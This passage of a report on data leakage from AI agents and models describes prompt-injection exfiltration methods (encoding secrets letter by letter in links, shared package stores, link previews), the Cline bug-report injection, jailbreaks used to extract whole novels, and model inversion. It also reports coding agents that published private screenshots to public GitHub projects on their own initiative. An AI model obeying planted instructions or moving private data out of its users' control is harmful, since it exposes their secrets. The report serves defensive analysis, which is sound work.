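Radware's researchers also got around a rule about the order in which ChatGPT could use its features. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat once it had read from a connected service, but it could still use its memory first and the connected service afterwards. A shared file could therefore add an instruction to memory telling ChatGPT to read the attacker's email before every reply. Radware says OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025.

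The method was at least two years old by then, as Rehberger had described using one link per letter in 2023. In June 2024, Schwartzman used prepared links to get a user's age range and postal code out of ChatGPT, which at that time opened only addresses that appeared in the prompt (*Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, 2024). He could send only ten characters at a time because of a limit of ten links per prompt. He reported the problem to OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which judged it not applicable.

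### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Butler Lampson, 1973) explains why such channels are hard to eliminate. Lampson describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure the program can't pass on what it learns. Blocking the program's files and messages isn't enough, because it could still encode a secret in the size of its bill, or lock and unlock a file in a pattern that another program can detect. It could also alternate between heavy computing and rest, so that an accomplice could read the message by measuring the load on the machine. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information.

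The general principle is that any choice an outsider can observe can carry information. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent chooses among N equally likely links, each choice therefore tells the observer

log₂ N bits.

With 37 links, each request carries about 5.2 bits. A 20-character name takes 20 requests, which together carry about 104 bits. The table shows how many requests other secrets would need.

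| Secret | Possible values | Requests with 37 links |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company has a contract with Birch | 2 | 1 |
| A bracket price from 1.00 to 9.99 | 900 | 2 |
| A 20-character name | 37²⁰ | 20 |
| A random 40-character access key, with 64 possible characters | 64⁴⁰ | 47 |
| A contract of 30,000 letters, digits and spaces | 37³⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 30,000, or fewer if compressed |

An attacker with more links needs fewer requests. With 4,096 links, each request carries 12 bits, so sending the name takes nine requests. Even one fixed link can carry a bit, because the agent can either open it or not. If Alder can read the log of a page that the purchasing assistant is allowed to open, a planted instruction could reveal whether Birch charges less than 4 a bracket by having the assistant open the page only if it does.

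These figures assume that the model always encodes the secret correctly, but in practice it may make mistakes. *Silent Egress* (2026), which studied agents that automatically load link previews, found that a hostile page caused an unintended request about 89 percent of the time, but that splitting the secret over several requests cut successful leaks by 73 percent. Schwartzman had to supply a short program because ChatGPT kept choosing the wrong links. By September 2025 this was much less of an obstacle, since Radware reported a 100 percent success rate for an improved version of its attack.

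Lampson's full solution was to let the customer determine everything an outsider could observe about the program, even if that meant slowing it down or adding meaningless activity. He also mentioned a less demanding option: limiting how much information the hidden channels can carry. A limit of ten requests would keep almost all of the contract archive safe from an attacker with 37 links, but it would not protect the price of a bracket, which takes only two requests to leak.

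### Deciding which links an agent may open

*Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes OpenAI's current rule, which reduces what an attacker can do with links. ChatGPT may fetch an address automatically only if OpenAI's crawler, which records public web addresses without access to anyone's conversations, has already seen that exact address. Otherwise, ChatGPT has to find another source or show the user a warning. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites because many respectable sites have addresses that forward visitors elsewhere, and because a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to ignore them.

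This blocks an address that contains Birch's price, unless that address was already public. It also makes prepared links harder to use, because the attacker must first get them into the index, but it doesn't rule them out. Embrace The Red points out that anyone with a fairly large website probably has 36 indexed pages, enough to use one for each letter and digit, and that a determined attacker could use thousands.

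Rehberger suggests preventing an agent from requesting the same page twice in a session. An attacker who had only 36 pages and couldn't tell the order of the requests would then learn at most 36 bits, or about seven characters. With 740 indexed pages, however, the attacker could again use a different set of pages for each character position. Rehberger calls OpenAI's rule a significant improvement but doubts that every team at OpenAI will apply it. When he tested an earlier version of the rule, the ChatGPT apps for Macs and iPhones didn't have it. OpenAI says the rule now covers browsing in Atlas and both searching and browsing in Deep Research.

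Anthropic's rule for Claude's web-fetch tool had a similar purpose but a larger gap. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site where each page linked to further pages, one for each possible next letter. The site told Claude that it had to find its user's profile to get in. Claude followed the links letter by letter, spelling out the user's name, home city and employer, which it knew from earlier chats. The site showed these pages only to Claude, so a person who checked it would have seen nothing odd.

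A ban on repeated requests wouldn't have helped, because each step led to a new address. Anthropic removed the exception, so Claude can no longer follow links from a page it has fetched. It paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the problem itself. But the leak worked six months after Radware had published the same idea.

Willison had been impressed by the tool's design before Paul's discovery. The basic rule held, since Claude never made up an address. The exception failed because it let the attacker write the list of addresses Claude could choose from. Claude can still choose among addresses in search results, but an attacker would first have to get his pages into those results.

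### Channels inside and around the product

An agent can also leak data without contacting the internet. ChatGPT runs code in a container, an environment that can't reach the internet or other users' containers. The code sometimes needs extra software, so OpenAI let every container fetch packages from one internal store. Containers could also attach notes to a package in the store, and any other container could read them.

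TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes how Check Point Research used these notes. The attacker left instructions in the store and gave the victim a prompt or shared conversation that told ChatGPT to look there. ChatGPT read the instructions, collected email from the victim's Gmail account and left it in the store. If the data was too long for one note, the code split it over several. The attacker's own session then picked up the data, and the victim got an ordinary answer.

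A check on outgoing web requests would have found nothing, because no request left OpenAI's network. The store was the kind of channel Lampson described, since his examples included shared files. TechRadar reports that OpenAI has closed the route, but Check Point thinks other companies' assistants may have the same flaw.

Software outside the agent can also give data a way out. Messaging services such as Slack and Telegram can fetch a preview of any link in a message. PromptArmor warns that if an agent is tricked into writing a link that contains private data, the preview request leaks the data as soon as the message appears, before anyone clicks. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, was exposed to this leak on Telegram in the default setup. An agent without a browser can still leak data this way, because the messaging service makes the request.

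### Thirteen thousand screenshots and no attacker

In October 2026, the security firm Glow reported that coding agents had published more than 13,000 internal screenshots from over 300 organisations. No planted instructions were involved. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations*, the screenshots included unreleased products, client information and financial data. The organisations included several Fortune 500 companies and a leading AI developer.

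Programmers often attach screenshots to a proposed change so that reviewers can see what it does. A person can attach an image to a change in a private project on GitHub's website, but agents usually work through text commands, which don't allow this. The agents therefore put the images in public projects and linked to them from the private ones. One agent explained that it had created a public project because reviewers needed to see the images and GitHub couldn't display them from a private project.

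At one company, agents wrote the workaround into a reusable set of instructions. Other agents began following it for every task and exposed features months away from release. At about a third of the affected companies, developers used a tool called gitshot, which leaves a tag that makes the images easy to search for.

These leaks require only two parts of Willison's trifecta, private data and an outward channel. An agent that reads only its company's own code and publishes to GitHub also satisfies Meta's Rule of Two. Both rules address attacks, but here the agent leaked data while trying to help its user. A company can't rely on removing untrusted content to prevent such leaks if the agent can still choose where to put private data.

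A list of approved sites wouldn't have stopped the agents either, because they need GitHub for their work. Labels could have stopped them, since only the company's staff may read the screenshots and anyone may read a public project. But Kolluri and colleagues' looser policy would have allowed the uploads, because no untrusted text influenced them. The company could also give its agents credentials that don't permit publishing, but that would have had limited effect here, because 93 percent of the images were in projects under developers' own usernames rather than the company's account.

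### Demonstrations and real thefts

Researchers usually report such flaws privately and wait for a fix before they publish. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its servers in May 2025, a month before the details came out, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* likewise finds no evidence of a ShadowLeak campaign against real victims. PromptArmor, however, published the Cowork leak while the flaw was still open. An attacker could have copied the method, though neither PromptArmor nor Anthropic reports that anyone did.

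The compromise of Cline, a coding agent, affected ordinary users. Cline's developers used an AI model to sort bug reports, which anyone could file. In February 2026, security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that text in a report's title could make the model run commands and, after several more steps, expose the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. About a week later, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version. People downloaded this version roughly 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it, and it installed another program, OpenClaw, on their computers. OpenClaw isn't malicious in itself, and no other damage is known, but the intruder could have chosen a program that steals files.

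The Cline attack didn't need a subtle channel because the model worked on a build machine that could run commands and contact the internet, next to a process that held valuable credentials. The tool only had to sort bug reports, so it would have lost little without those abilities.

The Cline case and the screenshots are stronger evidence of harm than the seven demonstrations, but neither shows an outsider using a hidden channel to steal a company's documents. In September 2025, Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars this way, and he expected people to take the risk seriously only after someone did. Criminals may find ordinary phishing easier, or may not have learned to use these attacks reliably.

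They may also have succeeded without anyone noticing. ShadowLeak left no trace on the victim's network, and EchoLeak's victim would have seen at most a broken image. Anthropic notes that after a planted instruction has misled an agent, the log shows only a successful call the agent was allowed to make. *Silent Egress* found that checks on the agent's answer missed 95 percent of successful attacks. The lack of known victims is therefore some evidence that such thefts are uncommon, but it doesn't rule them out.

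### Whether the list of channels ends

One argument for pessimism is that the same tricks have kept coming back. Microsoft blocked images in one assistant in 2023, but researchers used images against two other assistants in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from adding data to links, and within two months Radware was spelling out data with links that ChatGPT could use unchanged. Anthropic then left a version of that trick open in Claude. Lampson's principle also implies that as long as a secret can influence an agent's visible actions, no filter can remove every message hidden in them.

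The same record gives some reason for hope, because in most of these cases the company closed the route with a rule that doesn't depend on a model's judgement, such as a token check or a ban on following certain links. The routes were also less varied than the number of incidents suggests. Five of the seven leaks in the first table used a web request that the attacker could observe. One of the other two used an account on an approved service, and the other used a shared store. An engineer could have found both routes by asking where the agent can write and who can read what it writes.

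Several of the failed defences tried to recognise bad output while leaving the channel open. Microsoft's filter removed links written in one style but not in another. ForcedLeak and the Cowork leak got through lists that approved whole domains when the products needed only a few functions on them. The rules in these cases were too loose, so we can't infer much from their failure about an agent that can't make outside requests at all.

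How fully a company can close off the ways data can leave therefore depends on what the agent is for. Once the purchasing assistant has no browser and can't show images or links, an engineer could list the few remaining channels, such as shared stores, and recheck the list whenever the software changes. The buyer would still reveal something through his own decisions. If he asks Alder for 4.05 a bracket after seeing Birch's price, Alder can guess that a competitor's price is near that figure. But every negotiation gives away this kind of information, and the buyer decides how much to reveal.

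A general assistant that opens any page and connects to dozens of services has no such fixed list. Each service adds functions that other companies can change without notice, and each new feature can connect two parts that were safe separately. OpenAI describes its work on links as ongoing. Strict rules can make it slow and difficult to steal an archive through such an assistant, but a short secret such as a price or a password could still get out in a few requests. A company using the assistant would do better to keep such secrets out of any session in which it can reach the open web.

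## How much training text can be extracted from a model

Before the purchasing company lets suppliers query a model fine-tuned on its negotiation records, it needs to know how likely the model is to reproduce those records. The most striking experiments have recovered famous novels, which appear many times in training data, whereas a private email may appear only once.

### The standard test for memorisation

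A model has memorised a passage if training made that exact passage much more probable than similar text the model never saw. Researchers usually test for this by giving the model 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it produces the next 50. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), most researchers require an exact match. A model is very unlikely to get 50 tokens, or about 38 words, right by chance.

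*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1 and 10 percent of the sequences they train on. For 100,000 short emails, that would be 100 to 10,000 memorised emails. These estimates are averages for particular models and methods, so a company can't assume they hold for its own files.

Models are more likely to memorise passages that are repeated in their training data. Training on a passage once makes its words only a little more probable, and updates from other texts partly undo the change, but the small increases accumulate if the passage comes up hundreds of times. Larger models also memorise more, probably because they have more weights in which to keep the exact wording of one text without getting worse at predicting others. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier research found memorisation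 consistently increased with both repetition and model size.

How much a model memorises a text also depends on how much other text it trains on. For *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built to study memorisation, researchers trained models with one billion and eight billion weights on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with and without certain inserted texts. They found that models memorised the same inserted text less when they trained on more of everything else, an effect they call dilution. Fine-tuning sets are far smaller, so a company's records are diluted much less in fine-tuning than a stray web page is in pre-training.

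### A one percent chance, repeated

The standard test usually has the model choose the most probable token at every step, so it misses a passage if even one of the 50 correct tokens is only the second most probable. Chat services often pick tokens at random instead, in proportion to their probabilities, so they can produce a passage that the test missed.

The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

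p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

If the model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 99 percent, it will produce the whole passage in about 61 percent of samples. At 91 percent per token, the figure drops to about 1 percent. Even then, an attacker who takes 300 samples has about a 95 percent chance of getting the passage at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This kind of calculation overstated the danger of repeated prompt injections, but it works better here because each sample is a fresh random draw from the same model.

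The attacker still has to recognise the right answer. About three of the 300 samples would contain the real text, and the sales manager at Alder who wants an email to Birch has no copy to compare them with. He could look for recurring wording or use membership inference to rank the samples. He also needs an opening that leads the model to produce the email, whereas the standard test supplies 50 tokens of the real opening.

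### Comparing with text the model never saw

A model can produce a passage from its training data without having memorised it, most simply when the prompt contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* with OLMo 2 32B Instruct, whose training data is public. The model succeeded equally often with 3,000 training passages and 3,000 unseen ones, so its success with the training passages is not evidence of memorisation.

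Less obvious tests for memorisation can also give false positives. One published technique searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and treats success as a sign that the model memorised it. The technique finds such a prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's much-quoted line about missing every shot you don't take. But Cooper and colleagues also found one for a remark from the 2026 basketball finals, which took place long after the model's training ended.

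They therefore argue that every extraction test needs a comparison with similar text from outside the training data. For Wikipedia, they took 5,000 passages from entries dated before OLMo 2's training cutoff and 5,000 from entries dated after it. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and tested whether it could continue the passage exactly.

| Length of the continuation | Correct for training passages | False-positive rate, estimated from unseen passages |
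|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the ten-token matches would have occurred without memorisation, because such short stretches of an encyclopedia entry are often easy to predict. At 50 tokens, only one of the unseen passages matched, and on inspection that text had probably appeared elsewhere in the training data. The standard test's length requirement therefore screens out matches that result from predictable text rather than memorisation.

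The comparison becomes more sensitive when researchers use the probability of each continuation rather than a pass or fail. They give a training passage a score, its probability under the model, and count how many of N unseen passages score at least as high:

p̂ = (1 + number of unseen passages scoring at least as high) / (N + 1).

A small p̂ means that unseen text almost never scores as well as the training passage. With 5,000 unseen passages and a false-positive rate of about 0.1 percent, a training passage must beat the fifth-highest unseen score to count as memorised. By this measure, OLMo 2 had memorised about 2.6 percent of the 50-token continuations, more than three times the share that exact matching found. Comparing with unseen text can raise an estimate of memorisation as well as lower it.

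Much of what a model has memorised is impractical to extract. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code* and on a book by the same author published after Meta had trained the model. Passages covering 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* were more probable than any comparable passage in the later book, which is evidence that the model had memorised them. But an attacker taking 100,000 samples per passage could expect to extract only 12.3 percent of the novel word for word. The least probable memorised passages had probabilities near 10⁻²¹, and an attacker taking a thousand samples a second would need about seven times the age of the universe to extract one.

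This protects long passages better than short secrets. Someone who has the weights can put each of the 900 possible bracket prices into the sentence "Birch agreed to … per bracket" and see which one the model assigns the highest probability, without having to get the model to generate the email. They would still need a comparison, because that price might rank highest just because it is a common one.

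### From GPT-2 to whole novels

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that training text could be extracted from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They generated many texts with the model, ranked them by how likely each was to come from the training data, and checked the most likely ones. They recovered hundreds of verbatim sequences, including rare and sensitive material.

Chatbots are harder to test because their developers train them to answer people instead of continuing documents. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got around this by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It sometimes stopped repeating the word and produced training text, in one case more than 4,000 characters. The researchers didn't know what OpenAI had trained the model on, so they counted only output that matched a large collection of likely training text for at least 50 tokens.

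Developers have since added refusals and filters to keep memorised text out of answers. *Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025) found the repeated-word trick unreliable, but it describes other ways to extract memorised text that worked on openly available models, including some trained as chatbots. Researchers have also moved from extracting fragments to extracting whole books.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., January 2026) reports tests of four commercial models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. The researchers gave each model the first sentence or so of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If it did, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book's text. Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers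 used a jailbreak, and GPT-4.1 usually took many more attempts than Claude.

Over a whole book, one changed word would spoil an exact match, so the researchers measured near-verbatim recall. Software first finds runs of identical words that occur in the same order in the book and the output. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. If m is the number of matching words left and |B| the length of the book in words, then

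recall = m / |B|.

This measure is conservative because it excludes paraphrases and most passages that the model produces in the wrong order. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
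| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4 percent figure reflects both that refusal and how much it had memorised. The researchers recovered more when they started again at each chapter and retried after refusals. They warn against ranking the models by these figures, because they used different settings for each model and mostly report each model's best run.

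Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94 percent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other runs recovered at most 10 percent of a book, even though the researchers mainly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised. None of the four models could continue *The Duchess War*, a historical romance from 2012. They also failed on a novel published in July 2025, after their training, that was included as a control.

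The researchers reported the method to the four companies in September 2025, and it still worked on some of the systems three months later. All four models are now old, so the result can't show how their successors would respond. It does show that a refusal is weak evidence that a model contains no memorized text. The cost of extraction is less of a deterrent for trade secrets than for novels. A supplier would gladly pay $120 for a competitor's price list, which isn't for sale in a bookshop like Harry Potter.

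### Fine-tuning that restores recall

A model that no longer reveals a text may start again after further training. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 other copyrighted books and had them attempt each passage 100 times. The fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books by the researchers' measure, and the longest unbroken copy was more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had never copied more than 26 words in a row.

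The books used for fine-tuning didn't have to resemble the ones the models reproduced. Training only on Haruki Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 unrelated authors. Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well in a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, but training on computer-generated stories extracted much less text. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on text like that in the original data makes text the model had already stored accessible again.

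They could test the same books at three stages of Llama 3.1 405B's training, because Meta publishes the model both before and after it is trained to follow instructions. Before that training, their measure reached 92 percent, with one copied run of 2,680 words. After it, the measure fell to between 10.5 and 24.5 percent, depending on the book. Fine-tuning on Murakami then raised it to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent.

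Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects the headline percentages. A word in the book counts as covered if it is part of a run of five matching words in any attempt, and five words can match by chance. The summaries also supply names, events and sometimes phrases from the passage, so a good writer could reconstruct some of the original without remembering it. Even after fine-tuning on computer-generated stories, GPT-4o scored 19.4 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper wanted the whole procedure repeated on books published after the models were trained. He co-wrote both the study of commercial models and the one on comparisons with unseen text, so he is defending his own standard, but his objection to five-word matches is sound.

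The paper now breaks its results down by the length of the matching runs. In the tests across authors, 76.6 percent of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6 percent in runs of at least 50. Since average coverage was 48.5 percent, the long runs would make up less than 3 percent of a typical book. In extreme cases the share is much higher, and long runs in GPT-4o's output covered 68.9 percent of *Coraline*. Liu and colleagues also added checks against unrelated books and found chance matches well below their results, but these checks don't measure how much would match if a model were given summaries of passages from a book it hadn't seen.

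Cooper accepts that the long copies are genuine extraction and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning can reveal large amounts of memorised text. The dispute is therefore about how much text can be extracted. He estimates that the GPT-4o tests alone cost about $11,500, and points out that anyone writing the summaries needs the book. A supplier could face a similar obstacle, since he would have to know roughly what an email contained before he could describe it.

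*Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested recall of private facts rather than prose. The researchers trained small models on pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of one company's emails. Further training on Wikipedia text made the models worse at recalling the addresses. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own guesses at addresses, without supplying any real ones, and recall of 100 target addresses rose by 6 to 21 percentage points across six models.

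The same fine-tuning raised recall from 42 to 63 percent in a model that had been trained on the target email addresses, but did nothing for a matched model that hadn't. This comparison is convincing evidence that the gain depended on what the first model had already learned. The effect was much weaker when the researchers paired names with arbitrary answers, and also after they had used an unlearning method. An email address often contains its owner's name, which gives the model a clue. Birch's prices are closer to the arbitrary pairs, because its name gives no clue to what it charges for a bracket.

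A supplier who can only type questions into the help page can't fine-tune the model behind it. The danger comes from someone who obtains the weights or has permission to train the model further. The company could also cause the problem itself, for example if training the model on new emails next year weakens the refusals it tested this year.

### Booking assistants that reveal their customers

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to the company's help page in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*. Their bots handle tasks such as restaurant bookings. During a conversation, the bot keeps a short record of what the customer wants, such as the restaurant, the time, the number of people and a phone number. Developers train the bot on past conversations to produce these records, so records from those conversations can end up in the weights.

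The researchers made the bots generate many records, ranked them by how likely they were to come from training, and checked the top 100. When the attacker had no part of a real record, at most 67 percent of the individual details and 26 percent of the complete records were genuine. When the attacker already had part of a record, those maximums rose to 100 percent and more than 70 percent. NIST also warns that extraction gets easier the more an attacker knows. For example, a supplier who knows the product, the month and the competitor's name already has part of the record he wants.

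These figures measure how often the attack's best guesses were right, not how much of the training data it recovered. Some details, such as a booking for 19:00, could be right by luck. The attacker needs the probabilities of the bot's words, which many services don't show. The company can make this attack harder by returning only text from its help page.

Zhang and colleagues also found a less obvious cause, which is that the training data contains a new copy of the record for each turn of the conversation, with the latest details added. If a customer gives a phone number at the start, it may be copied into every later record, so the model trains on it many times even though it comes from one conversation.

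### A confidential record that appears once

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) defines a string as k-eidetically memorised if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in no more than k training examples. Low values of k cause the most concern, because a phone number found in one document is more likely to be private than a phrase found in thousands. The definition counts examples rather than repetitions within them, so a number repeated ten times in one document still has a k of 1.

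The high percentages for novels don't apply to a single email. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.70) between how many readers had rated a book online and how much of it the models reproduced. Popular books have more copies and quotations on the web. Cooper and colleagues found only one passage of *Killer Instinct* that stood out from unseen text, although the novel was in Llama 3.1's training data. If a model can show so little sign of having memorized a whole published novel, it is unlikely to reproduce one email among billions of documents word for word. Carlini's results with rare text show that this can still happen.

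Other findings do apply to business records. Refusing to reproduce a text doesn't remove it from the model's weights, and later training can undo the refusal. Repetition matters as much for business records as for books, and a company's records repeat more than they seem to. Developers often go through a fine-tuning set several times, so the model may train on a single email three or four times, and the same discount may also appear in several other documents. There is also far less other text to dilute these records, and fine-tuning comes last, so no later training will weaken what the model memorized.

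A document accidentally included once in a huge pre-training set therefore poses a small risk of verbatim extraction. There isn't enough evidence to assume the risk is also small for records in a fine-tuning set. If suppliers can query the model, the company should treat those records as recoverable unless it uses differential privacy to limit the effect of each record or has tested the model and found otherwise.

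The test that would settle the matter compares models that differ only in whether they trained on the record. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as counterfactual memorisation. If M(f, x) measures how well model f reproduces record x, then

mem(x) = average M(f, x) for models trained with x − average M(f, x) for models trained without x.

*Hubble* comes close to the right design for pre-training because it inserted known texts into the training data and trained matching models without them. It also trained versions that saw the texts during only one part of training, which helps to distinguish text a model memorized and then forgot from text it never memorized. The same comparison is still needed for larger models and for fine-tuning on business records, with each secret appearing a known number of times.

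The company could run a small version of this test itself. It would invent 3,000 suppliers and give each a random bracket price between 1.00 and 9.99. It would include a thousand of the prices once in the fine-tuning set, include another thousand five times, and leave the last thousand out. After training, skilled testers would try to extract all 3,000 prices by sampling the model repeatedly, examining its output probabilities, and fine-tuning it further.

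Because the prices are random, the testers can calculate how many they should get right by luck. Each guess has a 1 in 900 chance of being right, so with one guess per supplier they should get about one right in each group of 1,000. They would get five or more right by luck only about 0.5 percent of the time. If they got 40 right from the group that appeared once, the company would know that one appearance is enough for a price to be extracted, and should keep its real records in the archive. If they got only one or two right from that group but hundreds from the group that appeared five times, removing repeated details before training would help more than teaching the model to refuse.

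## What model inversion can recover

Unlike extraction, model inversion relies on indirect evidence, such as a predicted number, a list of probabilities or a change in the weights. Researchers first used the term for inferring facts about people from a model's predictions. In work on language models, the term now usually means recovering a prompt.

### A genetic marker from a drug dose

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) coined the term "model inversion" in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, a study of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose depends partly on the patient's genes. Medical researchers publish models that calculate it from genetic markers, age, height and other details, but they often keep the patients' records private. Fredrikson and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knows a patient's dose and some background facts could use such a model in reverse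 to learn a genetic marker.

The attacker lists every combination of characteristics that fits the known facts, with every possible value of the marker. He runs each combination through the model and gives it more weight if its characteristics are common and if the predicted dose is close to the patient's real one. He then adds up the weights for each value of the marker and picks the value with the highest total. In symbols, he chooses the t that maximises

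P(t | y, k) ∝ P(y | t, k) × P(t | k),

where t is the hidden value, y the dose, k the known facts, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose that 10 percent of people carry a marker, and that the model predicts a low dose for 80 percent of carriers and 20 percent of everyone else. Of 1,000 people, 100 are carriers, and 80 of them get a low dose. So do 180 of the 900 others. If the attacker learns that a patient takes a low dose, the chance that she carries the marker is

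80 / (80 + 180) ≈ 31 percent.

Her dose has tripled the probability, but the attacker's best single guess is still that she doesn't carry the marker.

Fredrikson and colleagues built a dosing model from the records of 2,644 patients and tried to use it to infer which of three variants of the gene VKORC1 each patient had. The attack was right up to 58 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for always guessing the most common variant. A model trained directly to predict the variant did only about 5 percentage points better than the attack. For another gene, CYP2C9, the attack did no better than guessing the most common variant, because a simple model of this kind captures little connection between that gene and the dose.

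*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) extended the idea to models that output confidence scores. A face-recognition model scores how likely a picture is to show each person it was trained to recognize. An attacker who has a name but no photograph can start with a blank image and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the score for that name. This works on the same principle as the warfarin attack, except that there are too many possible images to list, so the attacker has to search.

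The resulting image shows what the model associates with a name and isn't a copy of any one training photograph. It resembles the person because every photograph labelled with that name shows the same face. If a model sorted documents into "offers" and "contracts", the same search would produce something typical of all contracts, and Alder would learn very little about Birch's.

### McSherry's objection

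Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected in 2016 that this kind of inference works equally well on people outside the training data. The link between a low dose and a genetic marker is a fact about human biology. Someone could make the same guess about a patient who had refused to join the study, so a correct guess need not reveal anything about a participant. McSherry distinguishes secrets that people can keep by withholding their data from facts that others can infer without it.

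*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), written by privacy researchers during a dispute over the US census, makes a similar argument. Critics of the Census Bureau had shown that they could predict voters' ethnicity from names and addresses as accurately with differentially private census data as with the older data. The paper replied that differential privacy is meant to allow such predictions. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that Mr S smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk. But the studies didn't violate his privacy, since researchers made the discovery before he was born.

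The guess can still be harmful, although the objection is right about who supplied the information. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) cites Graham Cormode's view that a model creates a privacy risk whenever it lets someone infer personal facts more accurately, whether or not the person was in the training data. The paper adds that such inference is harmless "science" only if the attacker already knew the general pattern.

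A company's secret may be the general pattern itself, such as its bargaining habits. McSherry's distinction still matters when the company chooses a remedy, because leaving Birch's records out of training would protect only the details that no other records reveal.

### Comparing people in the data with people outside it

To separate the two kinds of leak, a tester runs the same attack on people in the training data and on similar people outside it. Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017) studied how this gap depends on overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training records too closely. Their measure is

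advantage = success rate on members − success rate on non-members.

An advantage of zero means the attacker learns nothing extra about the people who contributed data.

Fredrikson and colleagues had already made this comparison for warfarin, using 853 patients whose records they had kept out of training. The attack on VKORC1 was about 3 percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data. This gap persisted on average when they repeated the test 100 times with the patients divided differently. The attack's total gain over guessing was about 22 points, so most of that gain would have applied to patients outside the training data too. McSherry's objection therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the result.

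The gap is often small partly because the attacker has to tell a real record from a near copy. He tries each possible value for the missing detail and looks for the version that the model responds to as it would to a training record. *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2021) found that attackers had a negligible advantage at this, even against models that revealed who was in their training data. They did better when they only needed a value close to the true one, especially if the model had overfitted. An approximate price may be enough. If Alder learns that Birch charges between 4.00 and 4.20, it knows roughly how low to bid.

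Jayaraman and Evans added a comparison with an attacker who has no model. This attacker collects similar records and fills in the missing detail with ordinary statistics (imputation). In three of four tests on census and hospital data, always guessing the most common value was more accurate than three of the attacks they tried. They also built a new attack that reads the model's internal activations to find neurons that respond to the sensitive value. In one experiment, each attacker named the 100 patients they thought most likely to be Hispanic, and the table shows how many were.

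| Similar records the attacker already has | Statistics alone | With the model's answers | With the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An attacker who already had plenty of data gained almost nothing from the model, but one who had 50 records and could inspect the model's internals doubled his success. A supplier who knows only his own contracts is more like the attacker with 50 records, but the help page shows him only the model's answers, and attackers who saw only answers gained less in this test. Differentially private training didn't prevent the attack that used the model's internals, because it hides individual records but not general patterns.

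### Recovering a prompt from probabilities

McSherry's objection does not apply when the target is a prompt, because the attacker wants one particular text rather than a general pattern. The prompt may hold a user's private details or a developer's carefully written instructions. The purchasing assistant's prompt may also hold passages from contracts.

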